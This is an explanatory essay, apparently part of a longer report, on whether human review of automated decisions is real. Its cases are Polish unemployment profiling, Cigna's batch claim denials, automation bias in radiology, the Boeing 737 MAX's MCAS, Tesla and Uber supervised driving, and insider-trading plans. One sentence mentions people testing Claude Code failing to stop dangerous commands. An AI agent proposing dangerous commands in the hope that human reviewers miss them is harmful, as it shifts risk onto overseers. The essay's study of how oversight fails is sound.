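These laws assume that a person who can override a computer's decision will sometimes do so, but staff at Poland's public job centers rarely did. From 2014, a computer used unemployed people's personal details and questionnaire answers to assign them one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in well under 1 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. According to later accounts, this was because staff had little time, feared having to justify a change to their superiors, and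 believed the computer was objective. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found a legal flaw in the scheme.

The US health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on refusals to pay for treatment. Its software flagged claims that did not match the company's list of accepted tests for a condition, and the doctors could then reject them in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

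At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the 300,000 claims carefully. Reviewing them all at that rate would take about 100 hours. If the doctors had spent just two minutes on each of 3,000 claims, they would have used all of that time and had none left for the other 297,000.

Experiments can test how reviewers respond to suggestions that the researchers know are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent among the least experienced and about 45 percent even among the most experienced.

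Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily protect them from its errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI worked through several written cases with advice from a language model. They could ignore the advice and consult other sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in some of the advice. That group scored about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the group whose advice had no planted errors.

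These figures are easy to misread. The 45.5 percent from the knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites, for example, is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all their diagnoses. All these experiments also used more wrong AI suggestions than a good system would produce, and the participants' decisions affected no real patients.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better in a real workplace. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A computer gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the system calculate some scores from the wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later reconstructed the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

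The workers responded to the displayed score, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. They could not have known that the system was faulty, but they had heard the allegations themselves and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the risk independently of the score.

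Baum and Laux make a related distinction between people who form their own judgment alongside a machine and people whose judgment partly depends on its output. Both may have the same power to reject that output, but only the first group can check it independently. The Allegheny workers were closer to the first group, while a caseworker who sees only the software's estimate of a family's income belongs to the second.

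The county study is strong evidence that human review is not always a formality, but it has limits. The researchers judged the workers mainly against the corrected scores, which can also be wrong about a particular child. Workers in other offices may have less information or face more pressure to accept the computer's score.

### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

The override rate is the share of a machine's outputs that reviewers change. It seems a natural measure of whether review is real, but it combines three things:

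override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they change. The invented figures below, for 1,000 decisions, show how misleading the rate can be.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
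| Careful, with a good machine | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a poor machine | 200 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Picks outputs to change at random | 10 | 50 | 0.5 on average | 49.5 on average |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, 0.9 percent, but one corrects 90 percent of the errors and the other corrects 4.5 percent. The third has the highest rate and does far more harm than good. A law that set a minimum override rate would reward the third reviewer, and a company could meet the minimum by reversing a few unimportant decisions each month.

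A reviewer who changes nothing may also be doing the job properly. Baum and Laux point out that someone who monitors a system and deliberately lets its outputs stand would still have stopped a bad one. They regard this monitoring as a large part of effective oversight. However, a reviewer who wasn't paying attention would leave the same record.

In Poland, the low rate at which staff changed profiles would be reassuring only if the computer had assigned almost everyone to the right one. That seems unlikely when the profiles come from a short questionnaire about people's complicated lives, but the rate alone can't disprove it. The staff's reasons for not making changes are better evidence, because fear of a superior would discourage them from correcting a profile they knew was wrong. At Cigna, the time doctors spent on each claim matters more than the number of refusals, because a doctor can't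 weigh a medical record in about a second, however accurate the software is.

The researchers in the Allegheny study could separate the explanations because they knew which scores were wrong. An employer or regulator could get similar information without waiting for a fault, by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's output. If the benefits office did this for 200 cut-offs a year and found 20 mistakes that its caseworkers had confirmed, it would know that its low override rate did not show that the software was accurate.

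## Aircraft and cars approved on the assumption that a human would take over

Pilots and drivers may have only seconds to step in, while people who review benefit or loan decisions usually have time to think. Even so, regulators have let manufacturers count the human at the controls as a safeguard. American aviation guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would quickly correct a fault in its 737 MAX, which made the fault look less dangerous than it was. Car companies can avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles if the driver has to supervise. After fatal crashes, regulators in both fields began to ask for better evidence that pilots and drivers could respond as assumed.

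### How the 737 MAX came to depend on one sensor

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up further when it was already pitched steeply. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how it worked. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

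The pilots had two overrides, either of which would have satisfied the sample rule. Switches on the control wheels stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer back, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Two cutout switches between the pilots' seats stopped MCAS for as long as they stayed off, but they also disabled the switches on the control wheels, so the pilots had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

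Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer has to rate the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Worse ratings bring stricter design requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let manufacturers take the pilots' response into account in these ratings. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing expected pilots to do this within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

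Boeing therefore rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which covers a heavier workload or reduced control but not the loss of the aircraft. A major rating did not require a backup sensor, so MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, although every MAX carried two. The version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used two sensors. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, because the FAA does not allow the failure of one part to cause a catastrophe.

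A calculation with an invented failure rate shows how much the assumption about pilots had to support. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours. FAA guidance expects a catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Even without the ban on single failures, pilots could then fail to recover only once in 10,000 activations:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

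Boeing could not have demonstrated that level of reliability with a few pilots in a simulator, but it did not have to because it had rated the failure as major.

### What Boeing's tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several warnings. One was the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. Others indicated that the two sides of the cockpit had different readings for airspeed and altitude. Pilots in a real emergency would first have to work out which of these warnings to deal with, while the pilots in the test had one obvious problem to solve.

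An early simulator test should have raised doubts. In November 2012 a Boeing engineer described how two test pilots had handled a runaway stabilizer. One responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognize the problem quickly enough.

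The finding comes from one pilot who reacted slowly in a demanding turn outside normal flight, so it can't be used to estimate how often airline pilots would be slow. Still, a test pilot is unlikely to be worse at this than the average airline pilot. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The MAX program's chief engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee.

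Other Boeing engineers also asked good questions. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had counteracted a test pilot's corrections in flight, another wrote that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Colleagues met to discuss these concerns and decided that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign. In their notes on the test pilot's complaint, they wrote "No real requirement violation". The engineers may sincerely have believed that pilots would cope, but the certification rules gave them little reason to check.

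The FAA had little evidence for its own guidance either. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the suggested reaction times. Accidents indicated that pilots could take much longer.

### Three flights with the same fault

Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on three flights, two of them by the same aircraft on consecutive days.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
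|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, October 28, 2018 | Used the cutout switches and adjusted the stabilizer by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Countered MCAS repeatedly with the switches on the control wheels | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Used the cutout switches, then apparently turned the power back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

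The crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot traveling in the cockpit, who recognized the problem and told the others what to do. The captain then reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the cutout switches, so the next crew did not know how their colleagues had solved the problem.

On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few activations, which they did not fully reverse. The captain had flown 737s for over 5,100 hours and the first officer for over 4,200, but neither had heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

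After that crash, the FAA told MAX pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But stopping MCAS left the stabilizer tilted, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they briefly used the switches on the control wheels, which could have worked only if they had turned the power back on. Restoring power also allowed MCAS to activate again, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down.

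The cutout switches worked as Boeing had designed them to, but using them did not make the aircraft safe. The crew needed electric power to move the stabilizer easily, and restoring that power also let MCAS move it. A test that checked only whether the switches stopped MCAS would not have revealed this problem.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would recover, but they make a failure rate of one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

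Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash also found no violations, despite gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS. The House committee concluded that the regulations were "fundamentally flawed", because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but its account of the tests relies largely on Boeing's own documents.

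### What aviation regulators changed

Boeing rewrote MCAS before the MAX returned to service in late 2020. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't counter it with the control column. Pilots also have to train for the fault in a simulator. The redesign probably matters more than the training, because safety now depends much less on pilots reacting quickly.

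Changing the certification process has been harder. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and that the FAA develop proven methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that such methods were lacking.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* lists assumptions about how pilots react in emergencies among the concerns raised by the crash investigations. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, which contains part of the act, a manufacturer must show that its assumptions about how long pilots take to respond are realistic. It must base them on test data, analysis or another technical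 method, and take account of scientific consensus. This duty begins only after the FAA issues further regulations.

The act also requires new airliners to have an alerting system that helps pilots decide what to do first. The requirement applies to certificates issued from December 27, 2022, unless the manufacturer applied before December 27, 2020. A later amendment requires safety enhancements for the MAX, with deadlines that depend on when the FAA certifies its longest model, the 737-10.

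The FAA had to start with basic research. In February 2021, more than two years after the first crash, its list of new projects included a review of studies on how quickly pilots respond to alerts (FAA, 2021).

In August 2024 the agency revised its rules on how manufacturers assess failures. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is mainly about failures that stay hidden until another part breaks, and the NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed do not include the seven from 2019. The accompanying guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has more to do with pilots. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a failure should verify that:

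- the aircraft actually gives the warning, in all the relevant conditions;
- the pilots will in fact recognize it;
- they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also consider what would happen if the pilots responded late or not at all, and their response "should not be used in lieu of appropriate system design". Boeing's original tests would have had trouble meeting this standard, because they did not include the warnings that a faulty sensor sets off.

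The guidance still has a weakness. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake, so a manufacturer is allowed to assume that pilots will respond correctly if it shows that they can recognize a warning and that the response would not overload them. In the earlier calculation for the benefits office, this would be like setting the chances of noticing, deciding and acting to 100 percent once the office had passed a review. Such a review is much better than none, but this approach treats good evidence that people will respond correctly as if it were certainty.

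The FAA now also requires the boards that evaluate training for new airliners to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from both American and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Such pilots are a better guide than a manufacturer's test pilots to how ordinary crews will perform. But these boards decide what training pilots need, so slow reactions in their tests may lead to more training without changing the aircraft.

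### Why a supervised car escapes the rules

Car engineers also rate some hazards as less serious if drivers can usually control them, but the driver's role matters more in law. SAE International, a standards body, divides automated driving into levels. At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. From level 3 upward the car also watches the road, at least in some conditions. California law draws a similar line by defining autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a human physically controlling or monitoring it. Companies that test such cars on public roads must train their test drivers, carry insurance and report collisions. They also need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), while companies that sell level 2 systems do not.

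The distinction has a sensible basis, because a driver who uses cruise control is still driving, and it would be absurd to treat every such car as self-driving. But the level depends on what the manufacturer asks of the driver, not on what drivers do. If a level 2 system improves until it makes a serious mistake only once in several months, the driver has the same legal duty to watch but much less reason to think watching is necessary.

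Uber tried to use this distinction in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in modified Volvos that could steer, brake and accelerate by themselves. An employee sat behind the wheel of each car. Uber had no testing permit and argued that it didn't need one, because its cars could not drive without a person monitoring them. It compared them to Teslas, which owners were already using without permits.

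On the first day, the DMV told Uber to stop. Uber refused, and a week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The agency considered Uber to be testing autonomous technology, regardless of what the employee behind the wheel had to do. If it had accepted Uber's argument, almost any company could have avoided the permit by putting a person in the driver's seat, even though the rules were written partly for tests with a person there. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require a permit.

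Tesla has had more success with a similar argument. In late 2020 it told the DMV that the city-driving version of its Full Self-Driving software was a level 2 system, because the driver had to supervise it constantly. The DMV initially agreed that the software fell outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. In early 2022, after videos of dangerous driving circulated, the DMV told Tesla it was reconsidering.

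By early 2026 the DMV had still not reclassified the software, which Tesla now sells with the word "Supervised" in its name. In December 2025 it had instead acted against Tesla's advertising, adopting a judge's ruling that the company had misled buyers about what its cars could do and threatening to suspend its sales license for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the license. The new wording gives buyers a more accurate idea of their duties but does not help them stay attentive.

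### Checking whether the driver is watching

A level 2 system needs a way to tell whether the driver is supervising. For years, Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor that detected slight turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car warned the driver and eventually switched Autopilot off.

Drivers soon found that a weight on the wheel could produce the same force as a hand. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight made for this purpose. In 2021 engineers at the magazine Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on the wheel of a Tesla and got it to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. A more common problem with the sensor was that a driver could rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention in 2021.

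That August, NHTSA opened an investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had identified 467 crashes that fell into three patterns. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA could sometimes work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 crashes it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten or more. Misuse of the system appeared to play a part in 13 fatal crashes.

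These figures show that many Autopilot drivers failed to intervene when they had time, as the testers of Claude Code did with dangerous commands. The figures cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for Autopilot drivers, because NHTSA had no comparable count of trips without a crash. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that people could use so freely, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse.

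In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all the vehicles it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. A software update made the warnings to pay attention more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, NHTSA opened another inquiry, this time into whether the update was adequate. The agency had found at least 20 crashes in updated cars, and noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In October 2025 it opened a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, based on 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Some of those errors might leave even an attentive driver too little time to intervene.

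The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules has regulated the checks on attention directly. Its Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers driver assistance systems in countries that apply it, including those in the European Union but not the United States. Cars must monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, though a later version makes some allowance for hands-free systems. A driver who looks away for about five seconds gets a warning, which becomes more insistent if ignored. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention lose the use of the system for the rest of the trip.

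This is a much better condition than the presence of a steering wheel because the car checks the driver on every trip, whereas an inspector sees at most a demonstration. The car also has a fallback if the driver does nothing. Still, a car traveling at 110 kilometers an hour covers about 150 meters in five seconds, and a camera can detect where the driver is looking but not whether the driver has understood what is ahead.

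### Who takes the blame

After such accidents, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

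In March 2018, after Uber's move to Arizona, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The employee at the wheel had been streaming a television show on a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

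Investigators called the driver's distraction the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers as a contributing factor. Htin uses the case in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* to show how the driver can become a "liability sponge". Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to a lesser offense in 2023, and received three years of probation.

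The driver was partly to blame, since watching the road was the whole job. But Uber knew or should have known that people's attention drifts when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, and it was better able than the driver to address the problem. A second employee or working emergency brakes might have saved Herzberg even with the driver looking at a phone.

The sample rule could turn this tendency into law. A driver can interrupt a supervised car by braking, so the manufacturer would be presumed to have met its safety duties in every crash where the brakes worked. Injured people would then find it easier to sue the driver than the manufacturer. The manufacturer would have less reason to improve the warnings, because someone else would pay when drivers missed them. Drivers can't redesign the system, and most have far less money than the manufacturer to compensate victims.

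The human does not always bear all the blame, however. Some early commentary on the MAX crashes focused on the pilots' abilities, but in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In August 2025 a Florida jury found a driver who had reached down for a dropped phone while using Autopilot two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash. It found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The jury could divide the blame because it heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and marketed the system. A conclusive presumption of compliance would have made much of that evidence irrelevant.

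### Whether supervised cars are safer overall

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that supervised automation saves lives. Human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted. A system that makes new kinds of mistakes could still reduce the total number of crashes, and strict rules might delay its introduction.

Whether it does depends on how many dangerous mistakes the system makes and how many of them the driver misses:

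crashes per million miles = dangerous mistakes per million miles × share that the driver misses

Suppose people driving without the system crash once every million miles. If the system makes ten dangerous mistakes over that distance, the driver must catch more than nine of them for the system to reduce crashes. If it makes only two, the driver must catch just over half. A better system can therefore make up for a less attentive driver, but only if attention falls more slowly than the system improves. This comparison leaves out crashes that neither the system nor the driver could prevent, which would add to both sides.

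Tesla publishes the most favorable figures. It reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. The crash rate with Autopilot was therefore about 84 percent lower, but the figures don't show how much of that difference is due to Autopilot. Drivers mostly use it on highways, where crashes per mile are less frequent anyway, and they may switch it off when the weather or traffic gets difficult. Comparisons with the average American car are also skewed because Teslas are newer and have more safety equipment.

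Independent research has found much less benefit. Studies published in 2024 by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and an affiliated institute found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. Nissans with the most advanced system had fewer crashes of certain kinds, but this was also true on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explained part of the difference. The studies covered older systems than Tesla's current software, so they can't rule out that newer ones do better.

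Federal crash reports don't settle the question either. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated systems, including level 2 systems. But it doesn't collect data on how many miles people drive with each system, which it would need to calculate crash rates. Companies whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes, so they can look worse than competitors whose cars don't. A better comparison would use crash and mileage data for similar drivers on the same roads, with and without the system.

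The evidence is much stronger for automatic emergency braking. The same insurance institute has found that emergency braking combined with a collision warning reduces rear-end crashes by about half. The system can brake when the driver has failed to, and because the driver still does all the ordinary driving, they have little chance to lose the habit of watching the road. A car can have emergency braking without a system that steers for miles at a time, so the benefits of emergency braking do not justify relaxing the rules for systems that the driver only supervises.

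## Safe harbors in share trading and mortgage lending

In two areas of American law, proving one fact protects people from claims that they breached a broader duty, and researchers have measured how people respond. Executives have a defense against insider trading charges if they sell their company's shares under a plan made in advance. Mortgage lenders are protected from claims of careless lending if a loan fits a fixed definition. Regulators later rewrote both rules because meeting these conditions turned out to be a poor sign of good conduct.

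### How a trading plan protects an executive

American law forbids executives to trade their company's shares while they know important facts that the public doesn't. This is awkward for honest executives, who often receive much of their pay in shares and nearly always know something confidential. One who sells shares to buy a house may look guilty if the price falls a month later. The limits of the offense are also unclear, because no statute or rule expressly defines insider trading and courts have worked out the law case by case (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026, *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*).

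The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to give executives more certainty. An executive who has no inside information can write a plan that fixes, for example, how many shares to sell and when, and a broker then carries it out. If the executive learns bad news before a scheduled sale, the sale can still go ahead, and the plan provides an affirmative defense.

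Executives soon used the rule heavily. By 2006, about 45 percent of top managers' sales went through such plans, according to Sen, a finance researcher. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) puts the figure at 51.6 percent for directors and officers between 2021 and 2024.

The defense was strong but not conclusive. Courts usually did not treat sales under a plan as a sign of fraud, even when they came soon after its adoption, but judges rejected the defense in a few cases where executives had sold very quickly or in unusual amounts. Prosecutors did not bring the first criminal case for insider trading under a plan until March 2023, when the rule was more than twenty years old. They charged Terren Peizer of the health-care company Ontrak, who had started selling three days after adopting a plan, before the public knew that Ontrak had lost a major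 customer. His conviction in 2024 confirmed that a plan made in bad faith offers no protection.

### What the original rule left out

The rule set no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan and sell the same day. An executive could also keep several plans at once and cancel any of them at any time. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, explain how someone could profit from this. A pharmaceutical executive schedules a sale for shortly before the company announces the results of a drug trial. If the executive learns that the trial is going well, they cancel the sale and wait for a higher price. If the trial is going badly, they let the sale go ahead. The SEC's own guidance allowed executives to cancel a plan while they had inside information.

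Outsiders could rarely see how executives used their trading plans. Executives did not have to publish the plans or identify which sales came from them. When they used a plan to sell certain restricted shares, they had to give its date on a form, but from 2016 to 2019 they filed 99 percent of these forms by mail. The SEC kept the paper copies in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days.

Evidence of abuse appeared in 2009, when Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* compared executives who used plans with colleagues who did not. The study measured abnormal returns, a share's gains or losses compared with a benchmark such as the whole market. If a share does worse than the benchmark after a sale, the seller has avoided a loss. Sales under plans tended to come after good company performance and before bad, and the executives who made them did better than their colleagues.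 However, the study could cover only voluntarily disclosed plans, which may not have been typical.

Larcker and colleagues had much better data, because they bought records from a firm that scanned the paper forms before the SEC destroyed them. They studied 20,595 plans that 10,123 executives used between January 2016 and May 2020 to sell $105.3 billion of restricted shares. For each plan, they compared the share's return over the six months after the first sale with the returns of other companies in the industry.

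| Type of plan | Average return compared with the industry |
|---|---|
| First sale within 30 days of adoption | −2.5% |
| First sale after 30 to 60 days | −1.5% |
| First sale after more than 60 days | No sign of avoided losses |
| Only one sale, soon after adoption | −4% |
| First sale before the company announced that quarter's earnings | −2% to −3% |

About 39 percent of plans began selling within 60 days, and 49 percent covered only a single sale, which is hardly a regular program. Executives with single-sale plans avoided losses even when they waited longer to sell.

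The average gain was modest. The median sale under plans that started within 30 days was $573,000, and avoiding a 2.5 percent fall on that amount saves about $14,000. But the total could be large. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 Wall Street Journal analysis, which found that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan together made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months.

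None of this proves that a particular executive broke the law. Most of the money in Larcker and colleagues' sample came from plans with several sales, and those plans showed little sign of abuse. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them, although large sales and selective cancellations were a problem. The original rule may therefore have done some good, but it gave an executive who sold the day after adopting a plan the same protection as one who sold a fixed number of shares every month for two years.

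### How the SEC closed the gaps

The SEC adopted amendments in December 2022, and most took effect early in 2023. Each answered a known abuse.

| Abuse | What the SEC changed |
|---|---|
| Selling soon after adopting a plan, often before bad results | Directors and officers must wait between 90 and 120 days |
| Adjusting a plan after learning something new | A change to the amount, price or timing counts as a new plan, with a new waiting period |
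| Keeping several plans and choosing among them | The defense no longer covers overlapping plans |
| Using a plan for one well-timed sale | The defense covers only one single-sale plan in any twelve months |
| Adopting a plan while holding inside information | Directors and officers must certify that they have none and are acting in good faith |
| Manipulating a plan, or the timing of company news, after adoption | The duty of good faith lasts as long as the plan |
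| Keeping plans secret | Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt, change or end plans, and sellers must mark which sales came from one |

Directors and officers must wait until 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The wait never exceeds 120 days. Suppose an executive adopts a plan on February 1. Ninety days end on May 2, but if the company files its first-quarter results on May 8, the executive must wait until two business days after that. Any bad news the executive might have known in February will often be public by then.

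The waiting period is the most useful of these changes because it doesn't require anyone to find out what the executive knew. The certification is much weaker. The original rule already required good faith and no inside information, so the certification only adds a false statement for a dishonest executive to sign. The signature may still deter some people and help prosecutors.

The SEC also compromised. It proposed a 120-day wait for directors and officers but settled on 90 days. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, notes that the final rules impose no waiting period on companies that trade in their own shares. Executives can also still cancel a plan. Changing a plan's terms starts a new waiting period, according to BakerHostetler, but that doesn't stop an executive who wants to cancel a sale and keep the shares.

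### Trading since the amendments

Kim and colleagues examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a disclosed adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 percent before the amendments to 1.7 percent after them. Some of the remaining early sales came from older plans that the new rule allowed to continue. As the theory of safe harbors predicts, many executives now wait about as long as the rule requires, selling between 90 and 120 days after adoption.

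The 31.1 percent figure is probably too low. Before 2023, executives disclosed an adoption date for only about half of plan sales, and those who sold early had a reason to leave it out. Larcker and colleagues, who used mandatory forms, found 58 percent, though for restricted shares only. The fall was large on either measure.

It is less clear whether executives stopped profiting from inside information. Kim and colleagues found that shares did better relative to the market after plan sales than they used to, by 1.9 percentage points over 30 days and 6.3 points over 180 days. Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan shortly before disappointing earnings.

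The waiting period alone can't plausibly explain an improvement of 6.3 points. The share of early sales fell by 29.4 percentage points. If postponing these sales had been the only change, they would previously have had to do about 21 points worse than the sales that replaced them:

6.3 ÷ 0.294 ≈ 21

Even the worst plans in Larcker and colleagues' table avoided a loss of only 4 percent. The two studies use different benchmarks and samples, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between their results is very large.

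Something else must have contributed, perhaps the other amendments or the Peizer prosecution, announced a month before the new disclosure rules began. Share prices also fell sharply in 2022 and rose strongly afterwards. Kim and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing plan sales with other insider sales over the same period and by leaving out the 2022 fall, and they found that plan sales still improved more than the other sales.

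Honigsberg and Jackson suggest that tighter company controls were another cause of the improvement. Many companies require their lawyers to approve a plan, or ban trading before earnings announcements. From 2020 onward, law firms urged companies to review these policies, and a month before the SEC adopted waiting periods, one firm recommended them. The improvement was also largest at companies where early sales had been common, which had the most room to tighten. But few companies can have imposed a 90-day wait voluntarily, because early sales stayed at around 30 percent of plan sales until the amendments and then dropped almost at once.

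Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, were less favorable. They linked 158,000 sales to the dates of the plans behind them and found the same abuses before the reform. They agree that the SEC closed the loopholes but found no decline in executives' abnormal returns. They suggest that some executives had restrained themselves before the reform, and that others moved their opportunistic trades to just within the new rule's limits.

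Both studies found that executives obeyed the new rule, but they reached different conclusions about whether it achieved its purpose. Sales just after day 90 don't show whether it did, because an honest executive who needs money has no reason to wait longer than the rule requires, and a dishonest one may still know something that the latest accounts don't reveal.

Kim and colleagues found little sign that executives moved their questionable sales outside plans, where they would have no special defense. Plans' share of all insider sales fell only from 52.5 to 50.3 percent. Executives who had previously sold early cut their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did, mainly because they made fewer plan sales. Their sales outside plans stayed about level but still looked opportunistic.

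### Prompt disclosure worked better than late disclosure

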